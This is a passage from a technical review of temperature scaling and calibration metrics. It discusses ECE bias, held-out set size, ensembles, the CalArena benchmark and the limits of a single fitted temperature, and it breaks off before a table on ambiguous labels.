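Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, chose the temperature that minimised ECE. They studied when language models change their answers after receiving advice, and they needed a confidence score for each answer. For Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, they measured ECE on 40,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. ECE was lowest at T = 3.3, which they kept for their other experiments with the model. They describe this as the procedure of Guo and colleagues, who minimised NLL instead.

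Gemma still had an ECE of 0.09 at T = 3.3, which is large given that the temperature was chosen to minimise ECE. With 40,000 questions, sampling error can't be the reason, so a single temperature probably can't correct all of the miscalibration. Minimising ECE suits a study of confidence scores, but 3.3 is not necessarily the right temperature for comparing Gemma's NLL with another model's.

### Dividing the data

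Many public data sets come with only a training set and a test set, so the held-out examples have to come from one of them. Guo and colleagues took 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images. Ashukha and colleagues object that a network trained on the remaining 45,000 is no longer comparable with published networks trained on all 50,000. Taking the held-out examples from the test set avoids this problem but leaves fewer examples for measuring the loss, which makes the result noisier.

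A procedure called test-time cross-validation reduces the noise. It splits the test set randomly into two halves, fits the temperature on one half and measures the NLL on the other, then swaps the halves. The reported figure is the average of the ten measurements from five random splits. No example is scored with a temperature it helped to fit. When comparing two models, it makes sense to use the same five splits for both.

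Repeating the division removes most of the noise from the particular split, but not the noise from having only one test set. The ten measurements reuse the same images, so their spread is a poor measure of how the result would change with new images. Treating them as ten independent experiments would make the result look much too certain.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested how many training examples to set aside. Setting aside more gives a steadier temperature but leaves less data for training. For ensembles of four WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with one temperature per ensemble and the same held-out images for every network, the average test NLL was as follows:

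| Share of training images held out | Images | NLL without scaling | NLL with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.130 | 1.052 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 0.145 | 0.144 |

The figure of 1.052 has a standard error of 0.911 over ten runs, so one or a few very bad fits probably account for it. Such fits are unsurprising with only 50 images, because a network with a 5% error rate classifies all 50 correctly about once in 13 attempts, and then the best T is zero.

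The solver can also fail, as another result shows. In a setting with about 50 held-out images per network, the average error rate of the individual networks rose from 4.81% to 14.34% after scaling. No positive temperature can cause such a rise. One run in ten with an error rate near 100% would produce that average, and a negative temperature would produce such a run because it reverses the order of the classes.

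Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best. The percentage matters less than the number of examples, since 1% of their smallest data set was only 33 examples.

### How much sampling error costs

The large cat and dog network, whose optimal temperature is 3.14, shows how much a small held-out set can mislead. In a sample of 100 photographs, the number of correct answers varies around 90 with a standard deviation of 3. The fitted temperature makes the network's confidence equal to its accuracy in the sample:

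| Correct out of 100 | Fitted T | Confidence after scaling | NLL on new data | Cost against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 3.80 | 0.86 | 0.332 | 0.007 |
| 90 | 3.14 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 94 | 2.51 | 0.94 | 0.337 | 0.012 |

About one sample in four is at least as far off as 86 or 94. The temperature is then wrong by around 20%, but the loss hardly changes because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. Even with T = 2.51, temperature scaling achieves 97% of the maximum possible loss reduction of 0.367 nats.

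A general formula follows from the shape of the loss near its minimum. Let L(β) be the expected NLL on new data, β\* the best value and β̂ the value fitted to n examples. Then

L(β̂) − L(β\*) ≈ ½ H (β̂ − β\*)²

where H is the second derivative of L at β\*, which is the average variance of the logits. Each example also has its own slope at β\*, equal to its expected logit minus its true-class logit. Over the whole population these slopes average zero. Call their variance V.

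The fit chooses β̂ to make the average slope in the sample zero. If the sample's average slope at β\* is s, then β̂ − β\* ≈ −s/H. The variance of s is V/n, so the average squared error of β̂ is V/(nH²), and

expected cost ≈ V / (2nH)

If the scaled probabilities are the true ones, V and H both equal the average variance of the logit of a class drawn from them. The expected excess loss is therefore 1/(2n) nats, which is 0.005 nats for 100 examples, 0.0005 for 1,000 and 0.0001 for 5,000.

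The formula assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the data of interest, that n is large enough for the quadratic approximation, and that the best β is positive and finite. If one temperature can't fully calibrate the model, V and H differ. For the two-class model with confidences of 0.80 and 0.99, V/H is 1.7 at the best temperature, so the extra loss from fitting the temperature is 1.7 times what it would be if V and H were equal. For network A from the section on calibration and refinement error, the factor is 0.7.

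With d parameters instead of one, estimation error adds about d/(2n) to the loss. For matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, this is 10,100/10,000, or about 1 nat. The approximation isn't reliable when there are more parameters than examples, but the order of magnitude is right, since the loss with matrix scaling was 1.5 nats higher than with temperature scaling.

Measuring the NLL on the examples used for the fit biases it in the other direction. The fitted temperature suits those n examples slightly too well, so their NLL is about 1/(2n) lower than the optimum, while the NLL on new data is about 1/(2n) higher. The total gap is 1/n, or 0.001 nats for 1,000 examples. Two models scored this way have nearly the same bias, so most of it cancels in the difference between their NLLs.

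### A confidence interval for the difference between two models

The limited number of test examples usually adds far more uncertainty than the temperature does. To measure it, a researcher can score both models on the same m examples, each at its own fitted temperature, and subtract one model's loss from the other's on every example. If the differences have mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

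d̄ ± 1.96 × s_d / √m

Pairing the losses narrows the interval for their difference because models tend to fail on the same examples. At their optimal temperatures, the large and small cat and dog networks have NLLs of 0.325 and 0.500. If the small network is wrong on every photograph that the large one gets wrong, the paired interval for the difference with 1,000 test photographs is −0.175 ± 0.031. Treating the two sets of losses as unrelated would give ±0.053.

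With test-time cross-validation, each example has five losses per model, one from each random division. These five losses should be averaged before the subtraction so that the formula counts m examples rather than 5m. If the examples come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the groups are the independent units.

This interval leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted temperatures. A bootstrap can include it by resampling the held-out and test sets with replacement, refitting both temperatures each time, and recording the difference in test NLL. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* uses 300 such resamples to put intervals on its temperatures.

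Neither method accounts for variation between training runs. Both can show that a particular large network is better than a particular small one, but a claim about size in general needs several networks of each size. Lobacheva and colleagues trained at least 12 for this reason.

### Temperatures for ensembles

Temperature scaling can be applied to an ensemble before or after averaging the members' probabilities. The first method divides each member's logits by T and then averages the resulting probabilities. The second uses the logarithms of the averaged probabilities as logits and divides those by T.

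Suppose one network gives cat a probability of 0.90 and two others give it 0.35, with dog as the only alternative. The average for cat is 0.533. At T = 0.5, scaling after averaging raises this to 0.566. Scaling before averaging changes the three probabilities to 0.988, 0.225 and 0.225, whose average is 0.479, so the ensemble now predicts dog. Of the two methods, only scaling before averaging can change an ensemble's accuracy. The proof of convexity covers only scaling after averaging, so it is prudent to check a grid of temperatures when scaling before averaging.

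Applying the temperature before rather than after averaging an ensemble's predictions makes little difference in practice. Lobacheva and colleagues compared the two methods for VGG networks and WideResNets of many sizes and found similar calibrated NLLs, with scaling before averaging slightly better in most cases. They preferred scaling first because the loss at any fixed temperature then followed a power law in the number of networks, whereas with a high temperature applied after averaging, the loss could rise as the ensemble grew. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found nearly identical losses and best temperatures for the two methods, although they ran this comparison only once per task.

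Whether the members share a temperature matters more. With separate fitting, each network has the temperature that is best for it alone. With joint fitting, one temperature minimises the NLL of the ensemble's averaged prediction. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared them on photographs, molecules, forest data and news articles, using ensembles of four networks for the first two and eight for the others. These are the results with 5% of the training data held out:

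| Task | NLL, no scaling | NLL, separate | NLL, joint | ECE, no scaling | ECE, separate | ECE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Molecules | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest cover | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News articles | 0.235 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

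Fitting each member's temperature separately made the ensemble's NLL worse on photographs and news articles. Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence and raises accuracy, so an ensemble of calibrated members tends to be underconfident. Joint fitting accounts for the averaging, so it is the right method for estimating an ensemble's calibrated NLL.

The gains from joint fitting were small because these ensembles were already close to their optimal temperatures. On the molecules, the NLL rose by 0.003 nats with joint fitting, which is the increase the 1/(2n) rule predicts for a held-out set of only about 164 examples. However, the standard errors are about as large as this increase.

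Joint fitting needs examples that no member has trained on, which is a drawback when data are scarce. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tried a compromise in which each network has its own held-out set and shares half of it with each of two neighbours, so that pairs of networks can be tested together. Every example still helps to train some of the networks. When they held out half of the molecules, this gave an NLL of 0.432, against 0.478 with one held-out set for all the networks. With 5% held out, the two arrangements gave similar losses on all four tasks, and with a single shared set the researcher can fit the temperature directly to the whole ensemble.

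## Why reported calibration gains can be too large

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 cases that Guo and colleagues tried, and many later papers use a fall in ECE as their main evidence that a calibration method works. ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions. The measured gaps depend on the bin boundaries and the number of examples in each bin, so a fall in ECE can differ greatly from the real improvement. Even an accurately measured fall can come from discarding information or from comparing a new method with a badly tuned baseline.

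### How opposite errors cancel within a bin

Suppose that a two-class model makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidences between 0.8 and 0.9, and that this range forms one bin. Half of the predictions are underconfident and half are overconfident:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 0.82 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Other 500 | 0.88 | 0.78 | +0.10 |
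| Whole bin | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

The ECE is zero, although every confidence is wrong by 0.10. Splitting the bin at 0.85 would raise the ECE to 0.10 without changing the model. NLL does not use bins and includes the full penalty for these errors. It is 0.443 here, and would be 0.403 if each group's confidence matched its accuracy.

Cancellation matters most after temperature scaling. Before scaling, a strongly overconfident network errs in the same direction on nearly all inputs, so few errors cancel and ECE measures them fairly well. The best temperature can leave some inputs overconfident and others underconfident, and these errors cancel when they share a bin. ECE is then too low after scaling, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

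Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. This is because gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel when they are averaged within a bin. Splitting the existing bins therefore brings the measured error closer to the true error or leaves it unchanged.

They also showed how large the underestimate can be. Take a two-class model whose outputs for class 1 all lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, let the true class be 1 for the lower outputs and 0 for the higher ones, in proportions that match the bin's average output. Every bin then looks perfectly calibrated, but the true probability is always 0 or 1, so the model is wrong by almost 0.5 on every input. Such a case exists for any choice of bins. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but ruling it out requires assuming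 that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, which researchers cannot verify from a finite sample.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice, using a VGG16 network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images to recalibrate the network's confidence, 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of predictions, and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. They calculated the error as the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins.

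ECE on ImageNet also rose with the number of bins, whether the bins had equal widths or equal numbers of predictions. The main measure rose on CIFAR-10 too, but the ECE results were inconclusive because the network was 93.1% accurate and its small calibration error was hard to measure on 8,000 images.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling and similar methods are less calibrated than reported. Their experiments used Platt scaling, so they showed the doubled error only for that method. Their theoretical argument also covers temperature scaling, because both methods output a continuous range of confidences.

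### How many examples calibration needs

Histogram binning avoids the measurement problem. It sorts held-out predictions into B bins and replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy. The model can then output only B different confidences, so a researcher can check each one directly. However, each bin needs enough examples of its own.

Kumar and colleagues proposed a compromise called the scaling-binning calibrator. It first fits a smooth function, as Platt scaling does, and then replaces each output with the average output in its bin. The labels are all 0 or 1, but the outputs within a bin vary much less, so a few examples are enough to estimate their average. On CIFAR-10, with 100 bins per class and 1,000 examples for recalibration, the calibrator's error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

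Their bounds show how the required number of examples grows. The last column is calculated with B = 100 and an error of ε = 0.02, leaving out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Task | Method | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach error ε | Smooth scaling | 1/ε² | 2,500 |
| Reach error ε | Histogram binning | B/ε² | 250,000 |
| Reach error ε | Scaling-binning | B + 1/ε² | 2,600 |
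| Measure an error of ε | Simple estimate | B/ε² | 250,000 |
| Measure an error of ε | Debiased estimate | √B/ε² | 25,000 |

The first row applies only if some function in the chosen family has an error that low. If no single temperature can correct a network's errors, more examples won't help. "Measure" means estimating the squared error to within half of its true value.

The debiased estimate in the last row comes from meteorology. If a bin contains m predictions and a fraction a of them are right, chance adds about a(1 − a)/m to the bin's squared gap. The debiased estimate corrects for this by subtracting a(1 − a)/(m − 1) from each bin's squared gap.

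### Why small samples push ECE upwards

Chance differences between confidence and accuracy make ECE too high when bins contain few examples. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidences near 0.8. If they all share one bin, its accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. If they fall into ten bins of ten, the average difference is about 0.10. The true error is zero in both cases. For B equally filled bins and n predictions with accuracy a, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is roughly

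0.8 × √(a(1 − a)B/n)

Using more bins reduces cancellation but adds noise. Noise alone would make ECE rise with the number of bins, so such a rise does not prove hidden miscalibration. In Kumar and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, which had 25,000 test images, noise could double an error of 0.02 only with more than 100 bins.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers to create artificial models whose true calibration error they could calculate. They then drew samples of different sizes from these models and compared the estimates with the true values. Binned estimates could be too high or too low, and the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size.

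The upward bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models. If a model's confidence is 0.10 too high, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it. If the true gap is zero, any chance difference makes the measured gap positive. In the example with 100 predictions in one bin, recalibration that removed a true gap of 0.10 would appear to lower ECE from 0.10 to only 0.03. Noise therefore makes a gain look too small. Cancellation has the opposite effect, and we can't tell from a single published ECE which of the two is stronger.

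The bias also differs between models. For a perfectly calibrated network tested on 1,000 images with 15 equally filled bins, the expected ECE is about 0.042 if its confidences are near 0.75 and about 0.021 if they are near 0.95. The more accurate network appears twice as well calibrated only because measured accuracy varies less by chance when the true accuracy is close to 1. A researcher who compared a small network with a larger, more accurate one could mistake this difference for an effect of size.

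Bins of equal width make estimates of calibration error more biased for networks that are confident about most inputs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most predictions fall into the top bin, so the lower bins hold few predictions and their measured accuracies are noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions had less bias for every binned estimator they tested. The data set affected the bias more than the network's architecture did.

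They also proposed an estimator that increases the number of equally filled bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Its average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimate, although the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models. Lane concludes that the two are about equally good.

These biases can change which method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression for each of the ten classifiers. With ECE, they chose the method with the lowest true error, as estimated from the fitted curves, for only three classifiers, compared with seven when they used the new estimator.

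Even the better estimator needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 0.02 reliably, and with fewer than 500 it could detect only errors above 0.10. The CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each, so small differences in ECE between recalibrated networks on these sets are weak evidence.

### A trivial method with an excellent ECE

Perfect measurement would not solve the whole problem, because a low ECE doesn't require informative probabilities. The vision transformer experiment of Chidambaram and Ge, in which they replaced every confidence with the network's average accuracy, makes this clear. They estimated that accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested the result on 40,000 others, alongside several standard methods:

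| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 0.0506 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 0.0453 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Average accuracy as confidence | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

On accuracy and ECE alone, the last method looks best, because it ties with temperature scaling for the highest accuracy and has an ECE about 14 times lower. Two other measures of calibration error, one using bins of equal counts and one using smoothing, also gave it 0.0018. So better estimators of calibration error can't reveal the lost information, but NLL and the Brier score do.

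A training penalty that pushes all confidences towards the average accuracy may lower ECE while making it harder to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

Chidambaram and Ge found that readers of many influential papers can't check for this. A 2019 paper by Thulasidasan and colleagues, which prompted much of the work on calibrating networks by training them on blends of images, reported only accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence. Several papers on ensembles and early papers on language models reported only accuracy and ECE or variants of it. Guo and colleagues reported NLL, but in an appendix. Chidambaram and Ge don't dispute these papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend always reporting a proper scoring rule alongside measures like ECE.

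The Brier score has to cover all the classes. Some papers compute it from the confidence alone, treating each prediction as right or wrong. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes always gives its highest probability, 0.002, to a wrong class and spreads the rest evenly. Its confidence-only Brier score is 0.000004, which looks almost perfect, and its ECE is 0.002. The full Brier score is about 1.0 and the NLL is 6.9, which show that the model is useless.

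### CalArena and improvement in a proper score

Berta and colleagues designed CalArena to compare recalibration methods without these faults. It contains saved predictions from nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set, most using tabular data and the rest using images. Each method fits its remapping on held-out predictions, and its result is the reduction in average loss on test data, measured with a proper scoring rule.

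This measure doesn't depend on bins, so errors can't cancel within them. It also exposes the trivial method, because losing information raises the loss. No remapping can lower refinement error, so any fall in expected loss must come from lower calibration error. Berta and colleagues use the Brier score for their main rankings because NLL can be infinite, but they report NLL too.

The ranking by ECE was very different. The table shows four of the methods on 832 two-class tabular experiments. Quadratic scaling fits the same term as temperature scaling, plus a squared-logit term and a constant. The ranks are out of 20, including the unchanged model.

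| Method | Fall in ECE | Rank | Fall in Brier score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, equally filled bins | 0.0244 | 1 | −0.0044 | 20 |
| Scaling-binning | 0.0226 | 3 | −0.0032 | 19 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0067 | 18 | 0.0024 | 11 |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0092 | 13 | 0.0036 | 1 |

Scaling-binning had the best ECE but the worst Brier score, and it lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. It makes calibration error easier to verify, but on these data it made the predictions worse overall. ECE and the Brier score rank the methods differently partly because binned ECE favours methods that themselves use bins.

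On these data, no method improved the models consistently. Even quadratic scaling's gain of 0.0036 was smaller than its margin of error, which was 0.0039 at 95% confidence. The gains were smaller still for advanced tabular models on tasks with more than two classes, where the best method lowered the Brier score by 0.0003 and temperature scaling raised it by 0.0002. A likely explanation is that many of the tabular models had stopped training when their validation loss was lowest, before they became very overconfident.

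Temperature scaling helped image classifiers far more, lowering NLL by an average of 0.54 nats in 20 experiments with more than two classes. Many of the predictions in these experiments come from a collection that researchers have reused in calibration papers since 2019. It includes predictions from ResNets, DenseNets and Wide ResNets, which are known for overconfidence. If a method is tested only on such networks, its gain can be large and real but is weak evidence of how much it would help a model that is already well calibrated.

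### Temperature scaling against matrix scaling

Matrix scaling can correct errors that a single temperature can't, but it needs so many parameters that it often overfits. Berta and colleagues developed structured matrix scaling to keep the flexibility and limit the overfitting. It works in two stages:

1. Fit a temperature, which brings the logits of confident and unconfident models to a common scale.
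2. Fit a full matrix and a constant for each class, with penalties on departures from the result of the first stage.

The second stage separately penalizes the multipliers of each class's own logit, the effects of one class's logit on another class, and the constants. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the number of held-out examples rises. The method therefore stays close to temperature scaling when there are few examples and can use the whole matrix when there are many.

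The next table gives the average reduction in NLL in the CalArena experiments with more than two classes. Negative numbers mean that the loss rose.

| Data | Experiments | Temperature | Structured matrix | Unregularised matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, classical models | 520 | 0.002 | 0.022 | −0.073 |
| Tabular, advanced models | 84 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | −0.032 |
| Images | 20 | 0.537 | 0.577 | −7.628 |
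| ImageNet | 8 | 0.040 | not run | not run |

Structured matrix scaling was better than temperature scaling on all three sets where both ran, but on images temperature scaling achieved 93% of structured matrix scaling's gain with one parameter. The averages for classical tabular models are uncertain, and the interval for temperature scaling is ±0.034. In a separate test on 1,365 tabular experiments, Berta and colleagues found that structured matrix scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin, while temperature scaling was not clearly better than no recalibration. The same group designed structured matrix scaling and the benchmark, though the code and data are public.

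Matrix scaling was too slow to run on ImageNet because it would have needed about a million parameters. Temperature scaling had the second-best NLL on that dataset, just behind a regularised form of vector scaling.

Results for individual networks bear more directly on comparisons between models of different sizes. These are the reductions in NLL on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Temperature | Structured matrix | Share achieved by temperature |
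|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.134 | 0.273 | 49% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.602 | 0.608 | 99% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth | 0.410 | 0.437 | 94% |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.961 | 0.970 | 99% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.858 | 0.869 | 99% |

Scaling by a single temperature removed nearly all the correctable loss for the four modern networks but only half of it for LeNet. NLL after temperature scaling therefore overstates the modern networks' advantage over LeNet by 0.11 to 0.13 nats, relative to structured matrix scaling. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LeNet was about 0.6 nats or more behind the other four after temperature scaling, so a correction of this size would not have changed its rank. It could change the order of two networks with closer losses. Unregularised matrix scaling would not be a useful check, because it raised the NLL of these five networks by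 8 to 38 nats.

### Comparisons with an untuned baseline

Many papers propose new ways of training a network to make it better calibrated. If the new network competes with an ordinary one at T = 1, its advantage may be one that a fitted temperature would also have provided. Suppose that on a two-class task an ordinary network is right 90% of the time with confidence 0.99, and a network trained by a new method is right 89% of the time with confidence 0.92:

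| Network | ECE | Raw NLL | Calibrated NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.325 |
| New method | 0.03 | 0.352 | 0.347 |

At T = 1, the new method has a third of the ordinary network's ECE and a much lower NLL. Once both networks have a fitted temperature, the ordinary one is better because it separates the classes better.

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) compares several training methods, including label smoothing and losses with explicit calibration penalties. Horowitz and Gal tuned every method by validation NLL and tested each network with and without temperature scaling. Fitting a temperature to each network changed the ranking by ECE, so the ranking at T = 1 depended partly on how far each network was from its optimal temperature.

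Their own method penalises a network for giving different predictions to images it represents similarly. Before temperature scaling, it did worse against its competitors on ECE than on any other measure. After scaling, it had the lowest NLL of all the training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings, so comparing methods after scaling can reveal an advantage as well as remove one.

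Horowitz and Gal explain why the two corrections might complement each other. If one image's confidence is 0.1 too high and a similar image's is 0.1 too low, pulling the two together reduces both errors. If both are 0.1 too high, pulling them together changes nothing, but a higher temperature can correct them. The results fit this explanation, though Horowitz and Gal assessed consistency across settings and did not test for significance within each one.

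A second case comes from medical imaging, where networks outline an organ or tumour by classifying every pixel. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes training losses that include a calibration error. These losses gave better calibration than training with NLL alone, but plain temperature scaling achieved calibration comparable to one of the two proposed versions and did not change the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

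*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports a similar result for SMART, a variant of temperature scaling. SMART reduced the ECE of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.005, while two training methods, UWG and MDCA, reached 0.014 and 0.036. For a vision transformer, SMART reduced ECE from 0.056 to 0.005, while the two training methods gave 0.063 and 0.108, both worse than ordinary training. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by Horowitz and Gal because it uses only ECE and compares a recalibrated ordinary network with specially trained ones that were not recalibrated. That comparison is unfair in the opposite direction, since it favors the ordinary network.

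Faulty software can also make a baseline too weak. In the 1,365 tabular experiments, the original temperature scaling code from Guo and colleagues often failed to converge and raised NLL by an average of 0.028 nats. A better solver for the same method lowered it by 0.015. Compared with the faulty version, a new method that left the predictions unchanged would have appeared to improve NLL by 0.028 nats. Guo and colleagues fixed the code after Berta and colleagues reported the problem.

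Methods that act during training have one advantage over temperature scaling, which *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* emphasises. They can train on every labelled image, while temperature scaling needs some held out. A fair test gives both methods the same total number of labelled images. The ordinary network trains on most of them and uses the rest to fit its temperature, while the new method can use any split. Holding out images harms the ordinary network very little when there are tens of thousands of photographs, but it could decide the comparison when there are only a few hundred medical scans.

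## When a single fitted temperature fails or does not transfer

A fitted temperature makes a comparison fair if a single value suits all the inputs, the held-out labels are the ones that matter, and the test data resemble the held-out data. When one of these conditions fails, the resulting error can differ between a small and a large network.

### Classes that overlap

Some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a blurred photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that temperature scaling can do very badly on such inputs if the network fits its training examples exactly.

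The theorem covers problems with k classes, where many classes overlap with a few others. It assumes that at each training example, the network's logit for the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than ln k, and the other logits differ from one another by at most a constant. It also assumes that the labelled class's logit barely changes in a small neighbourhood around enough of these examples, so the network is nearly as confident about new inputs there as about the training examples.

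An example with 100 classes shows the idea of the proof. Suppose new photographs close to a training photograph labelled "cat" are equally likely to show cats or dogs. The network gives cat a high logit and the other 99 classes the same low one. The correct forecast is 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, with an NLL of ln 2 = 0.69. Temperature scaling can lower the probability of cat to 0.5, but it has to divide the rest equally among the other 99 classes. Dog then gets a probability of 0.005, and the NLL is 2.99, the lowest that any temperature can achieve.

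The excess loss in this example is ½ ln(k − 1), or 1.10 nats for 10 classes, 2.30 for 100 and 3.45 for 1,000. A forecast that gives every class the same probability has an excess of ln(k/2), which also grows with the logarithm of k. Chidambaram and Ge conclude that temperature scaling becomes, in this sense, no better than random guessing when there are many classes. If a share 1 − α of each such class overlaps with others, their lower bound on the average excess is proportional to (1 − α − 1/k) ln k. The bound holds even if the temperature is chosen using the true probabilities, so more held-out data would not lower it.

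The result depends on the remaining logits being nearly equal. If the network gave dog a much higher logit than the 98 impossible classes, a temperature could do far better. In the ResNeXt-50 networks that Chidambaram and Ge trained on CIFAR-10, the highest logit on training images averaged 14.6 and the second-highest 0.4. These averages support the assumption of a large gap between the top two logits, but they don't show that the other logits are nearly equal.

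Chidambaram and Ge also studied Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of several examples and their labels. Where the classes overlap, it averages examples of cats with examples of dogs, so the network learns to give both classes a substantial probability. They proved that, under further conditions, a version of Mixup keeps the error bounded however much the classes overlap.

They then compared ordinary training plus temperature scaling with Mixup alone. The data had two classes of 300-dimensional points, both normally distributed, with means that differed by the same amount in every dimension. The Mixup results are for blends of five points. The second column follows from the definition of the data.

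| Difference per dimension | Best possible accuracy | NLL, ordinary training and scaling | NLL, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.259 | 0.273 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 3.733 | 0.678 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 4.298 | 0.744 |

The losses of 3.7 and 4.3 can't be losses at the optimal temperature. A very high temperature would bring the NLL close to 0.693, so a correct fit would end near or below that value. The experiments with noisy labels have the same problem. Chidambaram and Ge paired up the classes of CIFAR-10 and switched some of the training labels within each pair. With 25% and 50% noise, the NLLs after scaling were 3.21 and 5.95, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives an NLL of 2.30. They followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, and Berta and colleagues later found that the original code often failed to converge, which may explain the high losses.

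Mixup had a lower NLL at every noise level (1.31 and 1.77 in these two cases). On SVHN its NLL was lower even though ordinary training gave fewer errors. The experiments therefore show that networks that fit noisy labels exactly are extremely overconfident, but the experiments greatly overstate the loss that would remain with a well-fitted temperature. The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes the best temperature.

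A large network is more likely than a small one to fit every training example exactly. A single temperature could then remove most of the small network's calibration error but leave much of the large one's. In the example with 100 classes, a richer remapping could remove the excess by assigning the remaining probability to dog whenever the network predicts cat. Calibrated NLL would therefore understate how well the correct class can be predicted from such a network's outputs.

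### Errors hidden in parts of the input space

A model can also give two kinds of input the same confidence while being overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation of three groups of inputs, in which the true log-odds differ from the model's by −1, 0 and +1. When the model's confidence is 0.70, the true probabilities in the three groups are 0.46, 0.70 and 0.86. If the groups are equally common, the average is 0.68, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

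Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a way to find such groups without knowing them in advance. For each example they compute the outcome (1 or 0) minus the model's confidence. They train a small network to place examples with similar differences close together, then estimate the error for a new input by averaging the differences of its neighbours. In the simulation, the estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.95.

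The study applied the method to 12 language models on four data sets, which covered medical questions, general knowledge and human preferences between two answers. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in either the overconfident or the underconfident region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often made it worse on inputs where the model was already well calibrated.

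In several model families, the errors varied more across inputs as model size increased. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly across subjects, but they did not test this explanation.

Differences between inputs that share the same output cause grouping loss. Grouping loss is part of refinement error, so it doesn't make a comparison at fitted temperatures unfair. However, these differences also make the fitted temperature a compromise that depends on the mix of inputs. A test set with more of the inputs on which the model is overconfident would need a higher temperature, and a different model might score best on it.

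### Labels on which people disagree

Many data sets give each example the label that most annotators chose. Suppose that 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog" for every photograph in a set, and a network gives cat a probability of 0.80 each time. The majority label is always cat, so lowering the temperature always lowers the network's loss on these labels. But the network is overconfident about what any one person would say, and correcting its probability to 0.70 requires a temperature of 1.64.

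Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, proved that majority labels pull the temperature down in this way whenever the network gives the majority class a higher probability than the share of people who chose it. They measured the effect on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They fitted temperatures on half of the images and tested them on the other half, measuring NLL against the full spread of answers:

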